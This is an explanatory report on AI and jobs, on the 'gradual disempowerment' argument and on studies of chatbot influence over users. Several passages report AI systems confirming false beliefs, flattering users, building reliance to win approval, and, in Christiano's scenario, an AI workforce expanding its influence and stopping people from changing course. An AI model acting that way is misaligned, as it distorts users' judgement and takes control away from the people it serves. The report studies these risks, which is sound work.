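The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that these increases are the most plausible cause of the decline in young workers' jobs. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but they base their argument on public dates and a large set of job advertisements.

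In an analysis of 238 million American job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. By June 2023, almost half of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. OpenAI first let companies build on ChatGPT's models in March 2023 and launched a version for large companies that August, so it seems unlikely that firms across the country had already replaced their junior staff with AI by June.

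A general hiring freeze can also look like a cut aimed at young workers. If an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 22-year-olds turn 23 and no one replaces them. Every other age group stays about the same size because younger workers age into it.

If the occupation instead permanently hires a fifth fewer 22-year-olds, the youngest group is 5% smaller after one year, 10% after two, 15% after three and 20% after four, and then stops shrinking. Real firms also hire people aged 23 or 24, so the steps would be less regular. A single cut in hiring in 2022 could therefore produce a gap that widens steadily until 2026, close to what the ADP data show, so the steady widening is weaker evidence of a growing AI effect than it looks. If the gap keeps widening well after 2026, a single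 cut in 2022 can't explain it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on rates and has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity hardly changes their estimate. But the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

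Their *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) also concedes part of the point about timing. It reports that, with the adjustment for each firm, the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. Higher interest rates explain the 2022 fall in hiring well, but they are a weaker explanation for why firms were still hiring so few young people in exposed occupations in 2026, long after rates had peaked.

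### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) blame remote work for weak hiring of junior employees. Junior employees need supervision and learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so remote work makes them less attractive to hire. Remote work spread through largely the same occupations that AI could affect. Across 683 occupations, the rankings by exposure to AI and to remote work have a correlation of 0.77.

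Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025 to estimate how remote work and AI exposure affected junior hiring. When they looked at each separately, the two appeared equally harmful. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about five percentage points more in an occupation such as financial analyst than in construction carpentry, which is far less exposed to both. When they included both in the same calculation, remote work kept about five sixths of its estimated effect, while AI exposure kept less than a third.

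The management scholar Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler's study measures remote work only very indirectly and AI use even less well. His criticism of the remote work measure is too harsh, because Lambert and Schindler also examined firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022, and those firms later shifted their hiring towards experienced people. They had no comparable data on which firms used AI, so his criticism on that point is fair. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms with remote work were more likely to adopt AI afterwards, so some of the effect attributed to remote work could be due to AI.

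The effects of remote work and AI may also be linked. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning), the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate tasks that a machine could read. If so, both may have contributed to the decline.

The studies also disagree on the facts. In the ADP data, adjusting for remote work only reduces the shortfall for young workers in the most exposed occupations from about 18 to 15 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation has a larger effect, halving the shortfall to 9 points. Adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work together leaves 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that education may be part of how AI reduces employment, since language models are good at what people learn from textbooks.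 But the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* finds that employment rates have lagged among young adults of every education level, which an explanation based on office work doesn't predict.

To separate these causes, researchers would need records of which firms use AI, for which tasks and since when, linked to the age and occupation of each person hired. They could then compare firms that have the same remote-work policy and depend equally on borrowing but differ in their use of AI. If AI is the cause, junior hiring should fall in the jobs a firm automates, after it automates them. If remote work is the cause, junior hiring should recover at firms that bring staff back to the office.

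### Exposure and adoption

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not firms have adopted it. Suppose one insurer has handed most of its claims to AI and another has banned it. Claims clerks at both firms have the same exposure because they have the same occupation. A study of exposure alone would count any loss of clerks' jobs at either firm as a possible effect of AI, so it can't show that adoption caused the loss.

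Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closer to measuring adoption by using data on how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users mainly delegate whole tasks to the model, not in those where they mainly work with it. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. These patterns are some of their best evidence that AI caused the decline. But the data cover only one company's product, and the states that use it most may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

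Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, combine exposure with a measure of adoption, the share of job advertisements that list AI skills. Their data run to mid-2026 and show that, since language models arrived, the chance of finding a job has fallen more for people with high exposure and high adoption than for others, while the chance of losing one has changed about equally for everyone. They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that the "natural" unemployment rate, the level that remains when the economy is neither booming nor in recession, has risen by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 340,000 people in the American workforce. Hiring among the most affected group has recently shown signs of recovery. Their adoption measure tracks where firms want people who can use AI, which isn't the same as where AI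 does people's work.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested this more directly in Denmark by linking surveys of AI use at work to official employment records. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that the study found essentially no effect on earnings or hours, and that workplaces that adopted AI created and cut jobs at the same rate as before. Young workers' employment fell, but AI use didn't explain the decline. The study covers only about two years after ChatGPT's release, when most people who used AI at work were using a chatbot.

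### Firms that have adopted AI

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites a June 2026 study by the payments company Ramp in which employment at American firms rose by 10% over the two years after they adopted AI. The firms that spent the most on AI per employee accounted for the increase. The review also reports that only 5% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey say AI has affected their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses.

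The Ramp result is good evidence that buying AI doesn't usually lead a firm to shrink within two years. It is weaker evidence that AI creates jobs, because firms that are already growing have more money to spend on new tools. An adopting firm may also grow at its rivals' expense. Suppose ten firms employ 100 people each, and one adopts AI, wins customers and grows to 110, while the other nine shrink to 98. A study of only adopters would show 10% growth, even though total employment fell from 1,000 to 992.

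The timing of adoption also matters, because a firm with two years of post-adoption data by June 2026 must have adopted AI by mid-2024, before agents were in wide use.

| Study | Data run to | How it measures AI | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Exposure, with some data on use | Young workers in exposed jobs 19% behind; no general job loss |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | August 2025 | Exposure | Hiring fell before ChatGPT |
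| Lambert and Schindler | 2025 | Exposure | Remote work predicts the fall in junior hiring better |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | About late 2024 | Reported use at work | No effect on earnings or hours |
| Ramp | 2026 | Firms' spending on AI | Adopters' employment up 10% |
| Ahn and Carollo | Mid-2026 | Exposure and demand for AI skills | Weaker hiring; natural unemployment up about 0.2 points |

Only the studies with data into 2026 could detect an effect of agents, and even those cover just the first months in which many large firms were using agents. The findings of little or no effect are mostly evidence about chatbots.

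### Why missing jobs are hard to see

Layoffs often lead to claims for unemployment benefit and sometimes make the news, but a firm's decision not to advertise a job leaves no such record. If 12 of a company's 100 clerks leave each year and it stops replacing them, it will have 76 clerks after two years without having dismissed anyone. The people who would have got those 24 jobs don't know it, and they don't count as unemployed if they are working in a shop or have gone back to college.

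Most of the weakness in the youth labour market comes from weak hiring. In the ADP data, the rate at which young people left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so the employment gap between the two groups must come from hiring. In Canada, *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. That pattern alone doesn't point to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) explains that young people depend on new vacancies, so they suffer first whenever firms stop expanding. Yet the same bank's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment in its region to AI's effect on the demand for labour.

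Companies' own statements don't establish whether AI is causing layoffs. A growing number say that it is, but blaming AI makes a chief executive look better than admitting to having hired too many people during the pandemic. SIEPR suggests that some firms are cutting staff to free up cash for AI investment, in which case AI is a reason for the layoffs even though it isn't doing the work of the people laid off. Cappelli says employers tell him that AI is mainly an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Still, AI may have replaced some of the workers who were laid off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

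### How fast the effects could grow

Much of the disagreement about future employment is over how long firms will take to reorganise around AI. SIEPR describes one camp that expects AI to follow earlier technologies. Firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but the economic gains arrived only in the late 1990s, after companies had retrained workers and changed how they operated. The other camp points to how quickly AI has spread and how many kinds of office work it can do at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push unemployment to 20%, which could be catastrophic if it lasted.

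The sceptics' best argument is that firms need years to put AI to use, so the decline of 2022 and 2023 came too early for AI to have caused it. If so, the small effects measured so far are also weak evidence of what will happen once firms have finished adopting AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet accept that much could still change. According to Axios, economists at the New York Fed think that remote work has contributed to young graduates' difficulties but that AI may play a larger part from now on.

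The October 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, which uses ADP data, showed that young workers' employment losses in AI-exposed occupations had deepened. It also showed faint signs of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34.

The latest official figures SIEPR cites are from early 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates was then 5.6%, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Among workers of all ages, unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the fifth least exposed.

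## The argument for gradual disempowerment

Most of the debate about automation is over how people who lose their jobs to AI would get an income, but they might also lose their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, companies and cultures treat people tolerably well largely because they need them. If AI ended that need, institutions could gradually stop serving people's interests, even if no AI system rebelled and nobody planned it.

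The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told a similar story earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought AI was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by suddenly turning on its makers. In the first half of his story, AI makes us better at getting what we can measure, which isn't always what we want. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime by making crimes harder to report. Such failures add up to a slow catastrophe. In the second half, training produces systems that try to expand their influence, leading to a sudden breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is closer to the first half because it doesn't require AI that seeks power.

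### The six premises

Researchers call an AI system "aligned" if it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues use the word for institutions too. Their paper makes six claims, which we can rearrange slightly so that competition is a separate step:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, voters and audiences. A government that needs skilled workers pays for schools, and one that needs soldiers has to worry that they may refuse an order. Even harmful beliefs have a limit, since a belief that ruins the community that holds it tends to die out with it.
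2. AI becomes a cheaper substitute in each role. A calculator did the arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate, whereas AI could do both. It wouldn't literally replace voters, but their votes would matter less if politicians relied on AI to propose, draft and interpret the laws.
3. Competition punishes those who decline to substitute. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to faster rivals, and countries that do so fall behind their neighbours.
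4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people.
5. Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. A company that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes further automation easier.
6. The result can't be undone.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative" disempowerment, people may live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but have little say in where society goes. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Both would be permanent losses of control, but only the second directly threatens people's survival.

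### How capable the AI has to be

The paper says that people could lose their influence "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". This is a claim about the path, not the destination. Many small advances can add up to a very large one, and the paper also expects that AI may "compete with or outperform humans across nearly all cognitive domains". Only some of the premises depend on AI that good. ("Outperform" here includes doing an acceptable job for less money.)

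| Premise | Does it require AI that outperforms people in nearly all roles? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Institutions need people | No | It describes institutions before AI |
| 2. AI is a cheaper substitute in each role | Yes | "Each role" includes the ones that are hardest to automate |
| 3. Competition punishes refusal | No | A firm can undercut its rivals by automating a single task |
| 4. Institutions have less reason to serve people | Only for a complete loss | Partial substitution weakens people's bargaining power but leaves some of it |
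| 5. Losses reinforce one another | No | Companies already turn money into political influence |
| 6. The result can't be undone | Yes | If institutions still need people for something essential, people can bargain their way back |

The fourth premise is a matter of degree. If a country's power stations still needed human engineers, those engineers could make the government listen by threatening to strike, but they might bargain only for themselves. If 2% of people remain indispensable because AI can't yet do everything, the other 98% may still have lost most of their leverage.

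*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even limited systems may be hard to control if people use them on a large enough scale. That could lead to a long period of poor government, but the sixth premise's claim of permanent loss is much stronger.

### A state that lives on AI-run firms

Suppose a country raises $100 billion a year in taxes, $75 billion of it from wages, and taxes all income at 30%. A school programme costs $2 billion a year and eventually raises wages by $10 billion a year. The government gets $3 billion back in tax, so it gains $1 billion even if its ministers care nothing for children. This is the first premise at work. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

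Suppose AI becomes able to do most jobs for a third of the cost, and a government forbids firms to replace their workers with it. The country's economy then grows by 2% a year, while a neighbour's economy, which starts out the same size but has no such ban, grows by 6%. After 20 years the neighbour's economy is more than twice as large and can pay for an army twice the size, so the government lifts the ban.

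After the switch, $75 billion of the country's tax comes from AI-run firms. The $2 billion school programme now raises wages by only $1 billion a year, which brings in $0.3 billion in tax, so its net cost to the government is $1.7 billion. If ministers spend the $2 billion on power lines for data centres instead, profits rise by $10 billion and the government gets $3 billion back. Ministers can still pay for the schools, but they no longer have a budgetary reason to, so they would have to do it out of conviction or fear of the voters.

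The AI-run firms pay for most public services, so ministers listen when the firms ask for looser rules. The firms also spend some of their profits on persuading the public that AI makes better decisions than people do. Most people live on government payments, which makes protesting riskier for them, and automated police make protests less of a threat to the government.

Eventually the voters elect a party that promises to bring back human work. The party drops its promise, although nobody forces it to. Closing half of the AI-run firms would cost $37.5 billion a year, more than a third of the budget that pays the voters' incomes. The people who knew the old jobs have also retired, and the neighbouring country still has its AI.

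The weakest point in this story is probably the assumption that voters do nothing until the end. They could have demanded the schools, or a large share of the firms, while the change was still under way.

### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country with "rentier states", which live mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. People who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Drago and Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Collins sums it up in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* as the claim that states and companies won't care about people they don't need.

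There is good evidence that oil and autocracy go together. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. Kulveit and colleagues also mention the opposite case of South Korea and Taiwan, autocracies that had to educate their people in order to compete and became democracies after about two generations.

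But other evidence suggests that oil may not be the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, some since the nineteenth century, and found that they did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that oil began to hold back democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and kept more of the profit. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

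The Gulf monarchies complicate the argument further. Kuwait and Qatar hardly tax their citizens, yet they provide free health care and well-paid government jobs, so people with little political influence can still live well, at least while the money lasts. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and can't vote. The country needs foreign workers badly but can easily replace any one of them, so they have very little influence. This is a problem for the first premise because it suggests that being needed isn't enough to give people influence.

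The comparison with oil states may understate the danger, since even they need people as soldiers, police and officials, and an AI-run state might not. An AI-run firm can also threaten to move abroad if a government taxes it too heavily, whereas oil deposits can't be moved. Today's democracies, though, would already have courts, parties and a free press when the AI revenue arrived, as Norway did when it began earning money from oil. Oil states are fair evidence that a government's source of income affects how it treats its people, though they provide little evidence that the effect is irresistible.

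### Institutions that already fail people

The first premise assumes that institutions serve people reasonably well today. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens' views had almost no influence of their own, once they accounted for the views of the rich and of organised interests. If so, most people have less influence to lose than the argument suggests. (The rich and the average citizen often agree, though, so ordinary people still got many of the policies they wanted.)

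Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are "fairly aligned" with people's interests, and they acknowledge that states have committed genocide. Their argument requires only some limit on how badly a government can treat its workers for long, and there is one because a government that starves its workers eventually has no economy.

That limit is real but not very reassuring. The Khmer Rouge relied on the labour of Cambodia's people and still caused the deaths of about a fifth of them in under four years. Institutions also protect some people they don't need as workers, such as pensioners, who have votes and whose children have jobs. So institutions serve people partly because they need them, but clearly not only for that reason, and nobody has measured how much that need matters.

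### Whether people stay useful

One objection to the second premise is that people will always be better at something, or that customers will prefer a human nurse or priest. Economists add that even if machines are better at everything, people can still find work as long as there aren't enough machines to do it all. But that work may pay very little. If an AI system can do an hour of someone's work for $1, no employer has a reason to pay that person much more than $1.

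Wages may also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for years as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before it is complete. Wages rise at first because people are more productive while AI still needs their help with part of the work. If the chart is right, rising wages in the 2030s would be weak evidence about whether the second premise is true.

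### Competition and ownership

Tom Davidson made the most detailed case against the paper in a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He points out that competition doesn't require anyone to give AI their property, since the owner of a company can let AI run it without supervision and still keep the profits. He also thinks competition may be easier to restrain than the paper suggests, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and governments can regulate companies.

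He rejects the economic version of the fourth premise by the same reasoning. If AI systems can't own anything, all the income from their work goes to the people who own the firms. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could make new copies until the wages barely covered the cost of running the systems, leaving them nothing to save. A government could also tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

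Kulveit replied under the post that owners don't always keep up with a changing economy. The paper's example is the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's wealth before the Industrial Revolution and then lost power to entrepreneurs. He also noted that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. Davidson answered that this is already true, which is right, but it matters more when people can't work, because they have no wages to live on if they lose their investments.

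Davidson agrees that ownership would leave economic power in very few hands, since most people own little. He suggests the state could give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns. With $200,000 each and a return of 5%, everyone would get $10,000 a year without depending on the next budget. That would be better than annual payments, but a government could still confiscate the money.

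Kulveit and colleagues use the term "shifting the burden" for relying on one institution to make up for the loss of human influence in another. If people lose their economic power, the state can tax AI and pay them, but then they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Public opinion could control the state, but that depends on who shapes public opinion. Each answer may be reasonable on its own, but it relies on another institution that is under the same pressure.

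### Voters, presidents and kings

People would still have the vote, and presidents and chief executives would still hold office. Davidson expects the people at the top to keep their power, so he thinks the likely result is extreme concentration of power rather than the disempowerment of everyone. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the AI companies, could lose control if their AI is honest with them.

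Kulveit replied that formal power can become empty. In Britain, officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends the money. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution, not the person who leads it, and that person may end up approving whatever the AI proposes. If the AI instead served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and Kulveit thinks both citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

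Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power gradually or peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. Later kings gave up their powers partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused. So the monarchy is good evidence that rulers can keep their titles after losing their power, but poor evidence that they can lose that power without conflict.

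Davidson also asked why leaders wouldn't notice what was happening and change the AI's goals. One answer is that a ruler might be content to stay rich and powerful for a century and knowingly let AI take over afterwards. Rivals who thought further ahead might have to make the same bargain to keep up.

The paper's largest claim is that humanity as a whole could lose control, which would require even the few at the top to lose their power. The paper explains how most people could lose their influence much better than it explains how everyone could. For most people, though, it may not matter much whether those few keep their power.

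### Advice from AI

AI could also give people more influence. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests, and that honest AI advisers could warn leaders of a coming disaster and help them agree on how to avoid it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would speak for people and keep up with automated institutions.

People might not choose honest advisers. Trying to make the best case for the paper, Davidson imagined companies selling AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term dangers, because honest answers would make the companies look bad. He didn't find this very likely, since AI has to be truthful about anything its users can check, and that truthfulness may carry over to other questions.

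A more basic problem is that an adviser can serve its user perfectly and still make the group worse off. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example of seven firms, an honest adviser would tell each firm to automate, although all seven would earn more if they all automated less. The adviser would help only if it could also arrange an agreement that all seven would keep. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi similarly expects people to hand over power voluntarily, bit by bit, even if each AI is aligned with its user and developer.

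Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks the argument holds even if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wishes reasonably well. He accepts that it would fail if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson thinks that if AI met even Kulveit's lower standard, gradual disempowerment would be much less worrying than AI that seeks power. He adds that partial alignment probably wouldn't last, because people would have millions of AIs doing research to improve it.

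Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern better. That is a good reason not to treat every delegated decision as a loss. But delegating is safe only if people can take the decision back when the AI turns out to be worse than they thought.

### Culture

Davidson thinks people who keep their money will also keep control of culture, because they decide what to buy. He expects that if some people waste their lives on addictive AI entertainment, others will notice and copy someone else. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what people want to buy. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, that can influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people would still own the AI systems that produce culture.

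Ownership may not help much here. A company that owns an AI system has a reason to make whatever holds people's attention, and each company may do so even if its owners dislike the result. A stronger argument for Davidson's side is that people learn to recognise manipulation. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies develop such "antibodies", but fear that AI will produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people can learn to resist them.

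### The missing resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises the fifth and sixth premises. He argues that gradual scenarios leave out the social mechanisms by which people respond to a threat. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues does contain mechanisms, such as competition and lobbying, but he says its feedback loops all push in the same direction. He expects people who lose their jobs or independence to organise, and he sees early signs of this in the 2023 agreement that Hollywood writers won on the use of AI.

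Jedlička also thinks societies could react before very powerful AI arrives. If enough people believe it is coming, their fear could lead to laws, strikes or conflict that change how it develops. He calls this a "social singularity".

His criticism of the fifth premise is convincing. The economy, culture and the state can correct as well as corrupt one another, and the paper doesn't show which effect is stronger. His historical examples are less encouraging. He acknowledges that the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, had only a short-lived effect. Strikes such as the writers' strike work because employers need the strikers, and AI would reduce that need. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early on, while institutions still depend on people.

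Jedlička also objects to the paper's claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so AI may spread through them at different speeds. If one region kept people in charge, disempowerment would not be global. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that such a region would fall behind economically and militarily, as in the example of the two neighbours. Whether it could survive would depend on the size of its disadvantage, which is unknown.

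### Whether people could take their influence back

Christiano described the danger of waiting too long in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He imagined a society that has given its work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, people have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce is powerful enough to stop them from changing course. He said almost everyone who does anything in that society would be an AI that doesn't want to go back.

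Davidson, by contrast, thinks the slow pace of gradual disempowerment makes it sensible to leave much of the work until later. A takeover might give no warning, but gradual disempowerment would leave time to study the problem and respond, with help from better AI than we have now. The history of leaded petrol suggests he is too optimistic, since that harm was also gradual and regulators were still very slow to act. But the public might react faster to a loss of power than to a pollutant it couldn't see.

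*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is right that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment. People may still have the legal right to decide, other ways to do the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Showing that the loss was permanent would require separate evidence that each of these had failed. Kulveit and colleagues describe how that could happen but don't estimate how likely it is.

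The existing estimates are personal guesses. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance that humanity gradually hands over control and then dies out at 50%. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Measuring AI use more carefully won't by itself show whether people are losing power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that someone who uses AI to write all of their code hasn't necessarily lost any power, and may have gained some.

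## Evidence on influence in everyday AI use

In a small share of conversations, people give chatbots a lot of influence over their beliefs and personal decisions. The best evidence for this comes from a study of conversations with Claude. That study is about individuals, whereas the argument for gradual disempowerment is about whether the economy, culture and the state still respond to people.

### What people leave to Claude

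In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and two colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the study at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values.

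For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort her value judgement by pressuring her into putting jobs ahead of wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or it could distort her actions by writing a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks. Losing a skill doesn't count unless she needs it to understand the world or to act on her values.

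A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured whether a conversation could lead to such distortions. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations where this was very unlikely, such as routine debugging. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe". The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

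| What the conversation could distort | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

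The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion (about 9.5% in Anthropic's summary), compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software came up in about 40% of all conversations, which keeps the overall rate low. The rate could be much higher for a chatbot that people use mainly to discuss their personal lives.

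Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In about 720 conversations (0.048%), users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended a relationship or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In about 270 (0.018%), users seemed to regret something they had done on Claude's advice, such as sending a partner a message it had drafted. The true numbers may well be higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude.

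Users mostly invited this influence by asking whether they were in the wrong or what to write, and they seldom disputed the answer.

### From a rate to a daily count

Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, at 0.076%, but a rare event becomes common when enough people use AI. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users has one conversation a week, and the rate is the same as Claude's, the daily number is

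1.2 billion ÷ 7 × 0.00076 ≈ 130,000

With one conversation a day each, the estimate would be about 910,000. Both assumptions about how often people use ChatGPT are guesses, and its rate may differ because its models and users are different. In October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and at one conversation a week each, the estimate would have been about 87,000 a day. The growth in users since then would have raised it by half even if the models had stayed the same.

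This harm grows in proportion to adoption, as in the usual division, because each victim is harmed separately. If one man believes that his neighbours are spying on him and another that he is a prophet, each needs help, but society still functions. A million people with the same false belief about an election would be far more dangerous. Sharma and colleagues found that the distortions most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling, which suggests that most were private.

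### The trend and the ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The cause is unclear. The rise began around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months. People also talked more about personal subjects, but the rate rose within those subjects too.

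Better models may also have made fewer obvious mistakes. Users would then have sent fewer complaints about mistakes, and all other conversations would have made up a larger share of the sample. The proportion of thumbs down did fall, from 24% to 16%. But if the number of thumbs up stayed the same, that drop would have increased the share of other conversations by only about a tenth, so it probably doesn't explain a sharp rise. The kind of people who give ratings may have changed too.

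Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings were below average when users seemed to regret acting on Claude's advice, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Training models on such ratings might therefore teach them to encourage reliance.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favours answers that take over the user's judgement. Preference models predict which answers people will like, and developers use them to help train chatbots. The researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented conversations and had the model choose among them. The chosen answers took over the user's judgement about as often as the others did, so the model neither encouraged the behaviour much nor discouraged it.

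The invented conversations also show how hard it is to decide which answers are disempowering. In one, a parent asks whether to give in to a three-year-old who is screaming because the television is off. Two answers advise against it, but only one counts as disempowering, because the other adds that the parent knows the child best. A parent who gets the blunter answer seems unlikely to have lost anything important.

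### How reliable the ratings are

The study covers one company's chatbot, with each conversation analysed separately, so it can't show what most users did afterwards. Interviews would help, as would randomised trials in which some people use an assistant designed to hand decisions back to them.

Claude was also rating its own conversations. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one step of each other 96% of the time. That agreement is good enough to show broad patterns, but not to establish how often rare events occur. Severe cases of distorted belief make up about 1% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 rated. If it wrongly called one in 100 conversations severe, those errors alone could account for every severe case, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that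 small. In a separate test, the first filter erred in the other direction by removing about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

The study is itself an example of delegation inside an AI laboratory. Claude filtered, rated and summarized the conversations, and no researcher read the originals, to protect users' privacy. Claude also helped define the rating scale by inventing borderline cases and asking a researcher to judge them. People still chose the questions and drew the conclusions, and they learned things they could never have learned by reading 1.5 million conversations themselves. But if Claude failed to recognize some of its own influence, they would have had little chance of noticing. A laboratory that used its own models to measure how much of its research AI leads would have the same problem.

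### An adviser that people stop checking

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows mathematically how users could gradually lose the ability to ignore an AI's advice. That ability makes an AI that can only give advice seem safe. In the paper's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so he stops checking them, and a year later he can't work out the route without help.

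In the model, reliance (ε) is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. After each message, it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly the message builds it. Each time, the AI can give its most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful but more engaging one that does. It tries to earn as much approval as possible, and users who rely on it more also approve of it more.

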